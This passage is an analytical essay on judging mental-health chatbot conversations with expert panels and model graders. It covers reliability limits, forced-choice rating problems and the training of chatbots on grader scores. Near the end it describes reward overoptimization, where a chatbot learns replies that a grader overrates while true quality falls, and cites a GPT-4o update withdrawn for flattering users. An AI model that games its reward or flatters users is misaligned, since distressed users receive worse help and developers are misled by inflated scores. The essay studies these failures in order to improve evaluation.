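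About half of those patients stopped, whereas only 7% of Hannan and colleagues' clients deteriorated, so the clinicians were predicting a more common event. They had also treated the patients themselves. There was no evidence that their more confident predictions were more accurate, so an evaluator should be careful about giving more weight to the experts on a panel who sound sure.

### What expert agreement can support

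Expert agreement on a transcript can support a claim about the quality of the reply if the experts judged something the text shows and applied a shared standard. For example, if three clinicians agree that the chatbot never asked a user in danger about suicide, an evaluator can report that as a failure of good practice without consulting the user. Their agreement does not show that the standard itself is good.

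When experts agree about how much benefit a user felt, their agreement supports only a prediction, and the evidence from Kumar and colleagues suggests that the prediction may be poor. An evaluator who wants to know how users felt should ask them. If most users don't answer, the evaluator can still compare expert ratings with the answers of those who do, to find out how far to trust the ratings for the rest. Users who answer may differ from those who don't, so this comparison needs some care.

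Expert agreement alone can't support a claim about later change. It can be useful evidence once someone has shown that ratings of the same kind predict outcomes for similar users, as Fenton and colleagues did for observers' ratings of the therapeutic alliance.

Researchers already measure outcomes in trials of chatbots. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial by Heinz and colleagues in which users of an AI therapy chatbot became less anxious and depressed. A trial like that can show whether a chatbot helps people on average. To find out whether experts can recognize the conversations that helped, researchers would also need experts to rate the transcripts without seeing the outcomes.

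Researchers could measure users' symptoms before the conversation, ask users for a private rating straight afterwards, and measure symptoms again a month later. They would need about 194 users for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between the experts' ratings and the change in symptoms, at the usual significance level. The analysis should adjust for how unwell each user was at the start. People with milder problems may have easier conversations and also recover sooner, which would make the experts look better at spotting benefit than they are.

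Researchers could run a stronger test by collecting pairs of replies in which the experts agree that one is clearly better, then randomly giving each new user one or the other. If the better-rated replies improved symptoms by a fifth of a standard deviation, the trial would need about 390 users in each group to have the same chance of detecting it. A single conversation may well have a smaller effect, which would require a larger trial. The worse replies would also have to be safe enough to give to real people, so the trial could not test the failures that worry evaluators most.

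## What low agreement means for a model grader trained to imitate experts

Expert ratings are expensive and outcomes take months to measure, so developers often use a model grader, a language model that scores conversations in place of experts. Some developers train the grader on expert ratings. Others give a general-purpose model the experts' rubric, perhaps with a few rated examples, and check its scores against the experts' ratings. Both methods use the experts' ratings as the standard, so if the question the experts answered was ill posed, a grader can match their ratings perfectly and still not show whether a conversation helped the user.

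### What the grader learns

Suppose ten clinicians rate the cancelled-dinner conversation, and the developer trains a grader to minimize the squared difference between its score and each clinician's rating. The best score is then the clinicians' average rating, even if none of them gave it. If training rewards only exact matches, the best score is the most common rating.

When a transcript contains little evidence about benefit, the average or majority of the clinicians' judgments depends mostly on their priors. The two clinicians who started at 75% and 25% ended at 78% and 29% after reading the weak transcript. A grader trained on a panel with equal numbers of each would learn a score of 53%, but with nine optimists and one sceptic it would learn 73%. Changing the panel would therefore move the grader's score by 20 points, while reading the transcript moved each clinician by only three or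 four.

The grader learns any surface cue that helps predict the ratings, whether or not a clinician would accept it as a reason. If clinicians give slightly higher ratings to longer replies, the grader can score partly by length. Its scores will then vary between conversations partly because of length, which makes them look more informative about benefit than they are.

A model given only a rubric still has tendencies from earlier training. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), four model graders and three experts with psychiatric training scored replies in 1,000 single-turn mental health conversations. On a five-point scale, the models' average scores were 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts' for empathy, but only 0.12 to 0.25 points higher for safety.

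### How far disagreement limits a grader

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that HealthBench's 22.5% disagreement rate mechanically caps the score a grader can reach. There is a cap, but the disagreement rate alone doesn't determine it. For example, pairs of experts could agree about equally often on two hypothetical sets of yes-or-no items. In one set, 87% of experts favor the majority answer on every item. In the other, experts are evenly split on 45% of items and unanimous on the rest.

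| | 87% favor the majority on every item | 45% even splits, the rest unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Two random experts agree | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| A perfect majority predictor matches one random expert | 87% | 77.5% |
| A perfect majority predictor matches the majority of three experts | 95% | 77.5% |
| Three random experts all agree | 66% | 66% |
| Four random experts split two to two | 8% | 17% |

The first row is 0.87² + 0.13² for one set and 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5 for the other. If a share p of experts favors the majority answer on an item, a perfect predictor matches a random expert more often than a typical expert does, by (1 − p)(2p − 1). That advantage is zero for even splits and unanimous items and peaks at 12.5 percentage points when p is 75%. When pairs of experts agree 77.5% of the time, a grader's maximum match rate with a random expert can be anywhere from 77.5% to 87%.

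With two or even three experts per item, the two sets have the same rates of agreement, so an evaluator can't tell them apart. Four experts would be enough, because the set with even splits would produce about twice as many ties. Nearly all HealthBench cases had only two physicians, so its data can't show where in that range its limit falls.

According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709 as HealthBench's grader. F1 combines how many of the cases with a given label a grader finds and how often it is right when it uses that label. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". HealthBench's overall figures imply that one physician's labels would predict another's with a macro F1 of about 0.68. With perfect knowledge of how physicians divide on each case, a grader could reach about 0.78 if every case were an 87–13 split, or about 0.75 if all the disagreement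 came from even splits.

These estimates are rough because they pool all the criteria, and HealthBench may have averaged its score differently. They suggest that GPT-4.1 did slightly better than a single physician and still had some room to improve. Borgohain and Mariathas are right that much of the shortfall from a perfect score reflects disagreement among physicians, but the grader probably contributes some too.

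For ratings on a scale, the limit follows from the formula for the highest possible correlation between ratings and an outcome. If a grader always gives the same text the same score, its own reliability is 1, so

highest possible correlation with one expert's ratings = √R

where R is the reliability of a single expert. For Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists, R was 0.269 with all factors pooled and 0.087 for boundaries, which gives limits of 0.52 and 0.29. These figures apply when each rating comes from a psychiatrist picked at random, because the psychiatrists' constant offsets then act as noise. Against one psychiatrist's ratings throughout, a constant offset has no effect on the correlation, and the limit for boundaries could be as high as √0.31, or 0.56.

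Because √R is larger than R, the agreement between experts is a low standard for a grader to beat. At a reliability of 0.269, experts correlate with one another at about 0.27, so a grader that correlated at 0.35 with a random expert would seem to outperform them. Yet it would capture only about 45% of the variation in what the experts share, since √0.269 is about 0.52 and (0.35 / 0.52)² is about 0.45.

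### How graders compare with experts

Several tests report that graders match experts about as well as experts match each other.

| Test and grader | Measure | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, GPT-4.1 | Macro F1 | 0.709 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme |
| MedHELM, a jury of models | ICC | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| VERA-MH, four models tested separately | Alpha | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.77 |
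| Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median weighted kappa | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Borgohain and Mariathas report the figures from MedHELM, a set of medical tests for language models. They suggest that the jury scored higher than the clinicians because models are more consistent, not because they judge better. The square-root limit supports this explanation. With a reliability of 0.43, a perfect predictor of the clinicians' shared view could correlate at 0.66 with a single clinician, so the jury's 0.47 doesn't show that it judges better than they do.

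The VERA-MH and Kumar rows also compare unlike things, because the right-hand column compares individual experts with one another, while the grader's column compares the model with a combined rating. Combining ratings removes some of the experts' individual noise, so the combined rating is easier to match. For VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by treating GPT-4o as a fourth rater alongside the three clinicians. Alpha was then 0.76, against 0.77 for the clinicians alone, so GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

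The same comparison is possible with any panel of three or more experts. The evaluator leaves out one expert, combines the others' ratings, and measures how well the grader and the omitted expert each match the result. The evaluator repeats this for every expert, so the grader and the experts are measured against the same combined ratings.

It also helps to check whose ratings make up the consensus. The one psychologist among VERA-MH's three clinicians was outvoted in only seven of the 113 two-to-one splits, compared with about 38 if all three had been equally likely to dissent. The published counts imply that a psychologist matched a counselor or therapist 86% of the time, while the two counselors or therapists matched each other 76% of the time.

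The consensus matched the psychologist's rating in 443 of 450 judgments. A separate standard for each profession wouldn't explain this, because two counselors with the same standard would often have outvoted the psychologist. It seems more likely that the psychologists applied the rubric more consistently, though there were only two of them. Because the two sets of ratings are nearly identical, GPT-4o's alpha of 0.80 with the psychologists adds almost no evidence beyond its alpha of 0.81 with the consensus.

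VERA-MH's graders also missed some of the most serious failures. Where the consensus was "high potential for harm", the four models matched it 77% to 85% of the time. GPT-4o made the opposite error almost as often, and it most often disagreed with individual clinicians by choosing "high potential for harm" where they chose "best practice".

### Where experts agree and graders fail

In Kumar and colleagues' study, the model tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, the kappas for agreement among experts and the kappas for agreement between the model and the experts had a correlation of 0.67. Expert agreement thus accounted for about 45% of the variation in the model's agreement with the experts, so individual questions could still be large exceptions.

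The clearest case where expert disagreement can't explain the model's low agreement is whether the supporter dismissed the partner's emotions. The three pairs of experts had kappas of 0.35, 0.49 and 0.51, while the model's kappa with the median expert was only 0.17. If the experts' kappas behave like reliabilities, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.74 for three experts combined, so a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.86.

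The model also did worse than every pair of experts on whether a response was relevant (0.23, against 0.44 to 0.58) and whether it showed an understanding of the person's feelings (0.35, against 0.51 to 0.62). It did better than every pair on validating emotions (0.63, against 0.25 to 0.58), although the median expert was again easier to match. An evaluator therefore has to check each question separately, because overall figures close to the experts' can hide a question on which the grader is nearly useless. Misjudging whether a response dismisses emotions is a serious error when the chatbot talks to distressed people.

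Badawi and colleagues' results look better than Kumar and colleagues', but they are based on each chatbot's average over the 1,000 conversations. The consistency ICC between each grader and the experts was 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance and informativeness, 0.84 to 0.91 for empathy, and only 0.26 to 0.69 for safety. A high ICC here means that the grader ranked the chatbots much as the experts did, but it doesn't show that the grader could tell which individual replies were good.

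Averages over 1,000 conversations can be reliable even when single scores are very unreliable. If differences between chatbots account for just 1% of the variance in single scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.91 for the averages. Reliability also depends on how much the chatbots differ, and the experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96. This makes the poor safety figures harder to interpret. Badawi and colleagues suggest that models may lack the necessary expertise, which is one possible explanation.

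Their error figures come closer to showing how well the graders scored individual replies. Subtracting the squared bias from the mean squared error gives the squared error that would remain after correcting for each grader's general leniency. On empathy, that leaves a typical error of 0.85 to 0.90 points on the five-point scale. Some of this error comes from the experts' own inconsistency, but a developer who corrected only for leniency would still get imprecise scores.

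### Consistent scores on a contested question

A grader can give the same answer every time to a question that divides experts. When Bentley and colleagues ran each VERA-MH grader five times on the same conversations, alpha between runs was 0.92 to 0.98. Kumar and colleagues tested three models, which agreed at least moderately with one another on every question (alpha 0.51 to 0.75), including those on which the experts agreed very little. The experts' alphas ranged from 0.29 to 0.78.

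If an evaluator replaced the experts with three models and measured only how well the models agreed, the results would not show the experts' disagreement. The models may well agree because they learned from similar text and share the same habits, as the clinicians in a single clinic might. Rerunning one model is even less informative, since it measures only that model's occasion noise. A grader that gives the cancelled-dinner conversation a 3 on every run is perfectly reliable, even if half the clinicians would rate it 2 and the other half 4.

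Graders aren't always so consistent. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that models' scores varied so much between runs that, in the worst case, they were almost arbitrary. VERA-MH's graders may have been steadier because they had 30 specific items to answer. A developer can make an erratic grader steadier by averaging many runs, but the average will be no more informative about a question that the transcript can't settle.

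### Forcing a choice between reasonable answers

Some disagreement between graders and experts comes from the rating form. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of their work on response sets, show how a form that forces a choice can lead a developer to pick the wrong grader. They separate a forced rating into what the rater finds reasonable and how the rater chooses when both answers seem reasonable. For a yes-or-no question:

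share choosing yes = share accepting only yes + (share accepting both × chance of picking yes)

In an invented example, a developer wants a chatbot to keep using a reply if at least half the experts could reasonably say it helped. The experts who accept both "yes" and "no" all pick "no" when the form makes them choose. The graders' figures are shares of repeated runs.

| | Accepts only yes | Accepts only no | Accepts both | Chooses yes when forced | Accepts yes at all |
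|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Grader A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Grader B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Grader A finds the same answers reasonable as the experts do, but picks "yes" when both answers are reasonable. If the graders are scored on forced choices, A gets the item wrong and B matches the experts exactly. But for the developer's actual purpose, A is right to keep the reply, which B would drop.

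Collecting more forced choices wouldn't reveal the mistake. Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters can differ in which answers they consider reasonable and still produce the same forced choices, unless the form tells them what to do when several answers are reasonable. A 50–50 split may occur because the experts agree that both answers are reasonable, or because half of them firmly reject the reply.

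Guerdan and colleagues tested the usual method, choosing graders by how well they match forced choices, on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Graders chosen this way performed up to 31% worse than graders chosen with response sets. In their August 2025 preprint, Mistral Small ranked first of eight models at judging toxicity when scored by response sets, but seventh when scored by forced choices.

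The experts' response sets in this experiment were partly assumed, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to suppose how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values based on the models' behavior, which differed widely, with estimates from 0.1 to 0.53 for one task on the fluency of summaries. The 31% therefore shows how badly the usual method can go wrong, but doesn't measure its error with real experts. The tasks also concerned properties such as relevance, fluency and toxicity rather than benefit.

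Guerdan and colleagues propose remedies that are practical to try with clinicians. The simplest is to add an option for "both answers are reasonable" and explain when to use it. If experts have already rated the items but had to pick one answer, the evaluator can collect ratings with and without the new option on a small sample and use them to estimate how experts choose when they find both answers reasonable. In Guerdan and colleagues' tests, 100 items rated both ways worked almost as well as full information.

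### When the score becomes a reward

A grader's faults do more damage when a developer uses its scores to train a chatbot. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces replies, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. As a result, the chatbot can end up almost always giving the kind of reply that only a narrow majority of experts preferred.

Suppose 60% of clinicians approve of a reassuring reply to the woman who cancelled dinner, and 40% approve of a reply that questions her habit of cancelling. A grader trained on their ratings gives the two replies rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, and in that case the ideal result of training is

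odds of reassuring after training = odds before × e^(difference in reward / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot started out giving each reply half the time and λ is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The chatbot then reassures 98% of the time. The 40% of clinicians who disagreed have almost no influence on what users read, and if two or three members of a small panel had been different people, the chatbot might have learned the opposite habit.

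Averaging ratings also rewards features that some experts want and the rest don't mind. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrist C wanted every reply to identify the chatbot as an AI, while A didn't require it. If a grader has learned the average of their ratings, adding the disclaimer raises the score, so training would tend to put it in every reply. With a larger panel, the chatbot could make one such addition for each expert's preference, and the user would have to read them all.

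Training also favors replies that the grader overrates. Suppose a developer generates 16 replies to each message and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chosen reply's score will be about 1.77 standard deviations above average, but its true quality will be higher by only 1.77 times the correlation between score and quality. The developer sees the same rise in score whether quality improves by 0.88 standard deviations, as it would with a correlation of 0.5, or by 0.3, as it would with 0.17, the figure for dismissing emotions.

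That calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same, but it can fall as training pushes the chatbot toward replies that the grader overrates. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, tested this by using one large model in place of human judgment and training smaller models to imitate it. As they optimized replies harder for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

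The grader studies described above measured agreement on replies from chatbots that hadn't been trained on the grader's scores. Agreement seems to depend on the chatbot. In VERA-MH, GPT-4o's alpha with the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on those with the newer Gemini 3. Each figure is based on only 30 conversations, and its own replies may have been easier for GPT-4o to grade. Even so, a developer who validates a grader before training a chatbot on its scores should validate it again on the trained chatbot's replies, with experts who haven't seen the grader's scores.

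A grader's general leniency, by contrast, does little harm here, because adding 0.7 points to every reply's empathy score doesn't change which reply scores highest. Leniency matters when it's uneven. If the grader gives extra points to replies that open with a warm phrase, for example, the chatbot will learn to open with one.

### Remedies and their costs

The most cautious response to low agreement is to drop the question, as Rein and colleagues did when they withdrew their labels for safe and unsafe messages. The chatbot then can't learn one panel's opinion as though it were a fact. But training on the remaining questions may still change how much the chatbot helps people, and nobody will measure that change. A developer could keep asking experts the contested question about a small sample of transcripts and leave their answers out of the reward. A sudden drop in their ratings would at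 least be a reason to investigate.

Replacing the broad question with observable ones usually gives the grader a clearer target. A chatbot trained on VERA-MH's score for confirming risk would probably learn to ask users whether they are suicidal or unsafe. It might also learn to ask everyone, since the rubric rates an unnecessary question as suboptimal but a missing one as potentially harmful. Asking everyone may be sensible in a conversation about suicide, but it shows that a chatbot can score well on an observable question without paying much attention to the user.

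A developer who wants to keep the broad question can train the grader to predict the spread of expert ratings instead of a single answer. For a reply that divides clinicians 60–40, the grader would report 60–40. Guerdan and colleagues found that when only forced choices are available, a measure that compares whole distributions was the best way to choose a grader. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the experts' shares to the grader's:

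divergence = sum over answers of (experts' share × ln(experts' share / grader's share))

If experts split 60–40 on a conversation, a grader that predicts 60–40 has a divergence of 0, and one that predicts 95–5 has a divergence of 0.56, although both get the majority right. Checking the predicted split on a single conversation takes many experts, because with ten the standard error is still about 16 percentage points. A check that needs fewer experts per conversation is to pool all the conversations for which the grader predicts about 60% "yes" and see whether about 60% of the experts' ratings are "yes".

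Even if the grader predicts the spread of expert opinion, the developer still has to decide how to turn that spread into the single reward that training requires. The developer could use the average approval, or reward only replies that at least 80% of experts would approve of. The 80% rule would stop the chatbot from learning a habit that only 60% of experts approve of, but it would also favor bland replies that nobody minds.

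When experts disagree because they hold different standards, the developer can choose one and name it in the published results. For example, a grader might score replies by psychiatrist C's rule about disclaimers. Other people could then object to that rule, which is easier than objecting to an average. The developer has to defend the choice and show that several experts who share the standard can apply it consistently. Naming a standard won't help when the transcript lacks the facts experts need to judge the reply.

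To withhold the reward whenever experts would disagree, a developer would have to predict which replies those are, because training keeps producing new ones and experts can't read them all. Borgohain and Mariathas could barely predict from the text which cases physicians would dispute.

The best AUC for predicting disagreement from the text, 0.58, is too low to be of much use. If the predictor's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a developer who discarded the 22.5% of training cases most likely to be disputed would remove only about 30% of the disputed ones. Disagreement among the remaining cases would fall from 22.5% to about 20.5%.

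Labeling the user's messages works better, because the developer can choose the messages before training and have physicians check each one once. In the HealthBench subset labeled for uncertainty, 40% of cases had missing information or ambiguous phrasing, and these cases accounted for 59% of the disputes. Removing them would also remove examples from which a chatbot could learn to ask for the missing detail. It would be better to keep the messages and reward an observable behavior, such as asking a relevant question, instead of the contested judgment.

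The last possibility is to train on what happens to users. Their immediate ratings are plentiful, but training on them rewards whatever feels good at the time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably flattering, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Later outcomes, such as symptoms after a month, are closer to what most people mean by benefit, but they arrive too slowly and vary too much to score each reply, because a trial may need hundreds of users in each group to detect one small difference.

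Outcomes are more useful for choosing between graders. A developer could collect a few hundred conversations, follow up with the users, run several graders on the transcripts, and keep the one whose scores best predict how users fared, after adjusting for how unwell they were at the start. A grader trained on a minority of the experts might predict best. The developer would need to repeat the comparison as the chatbot changed and keep those users' conversations out of the training data.
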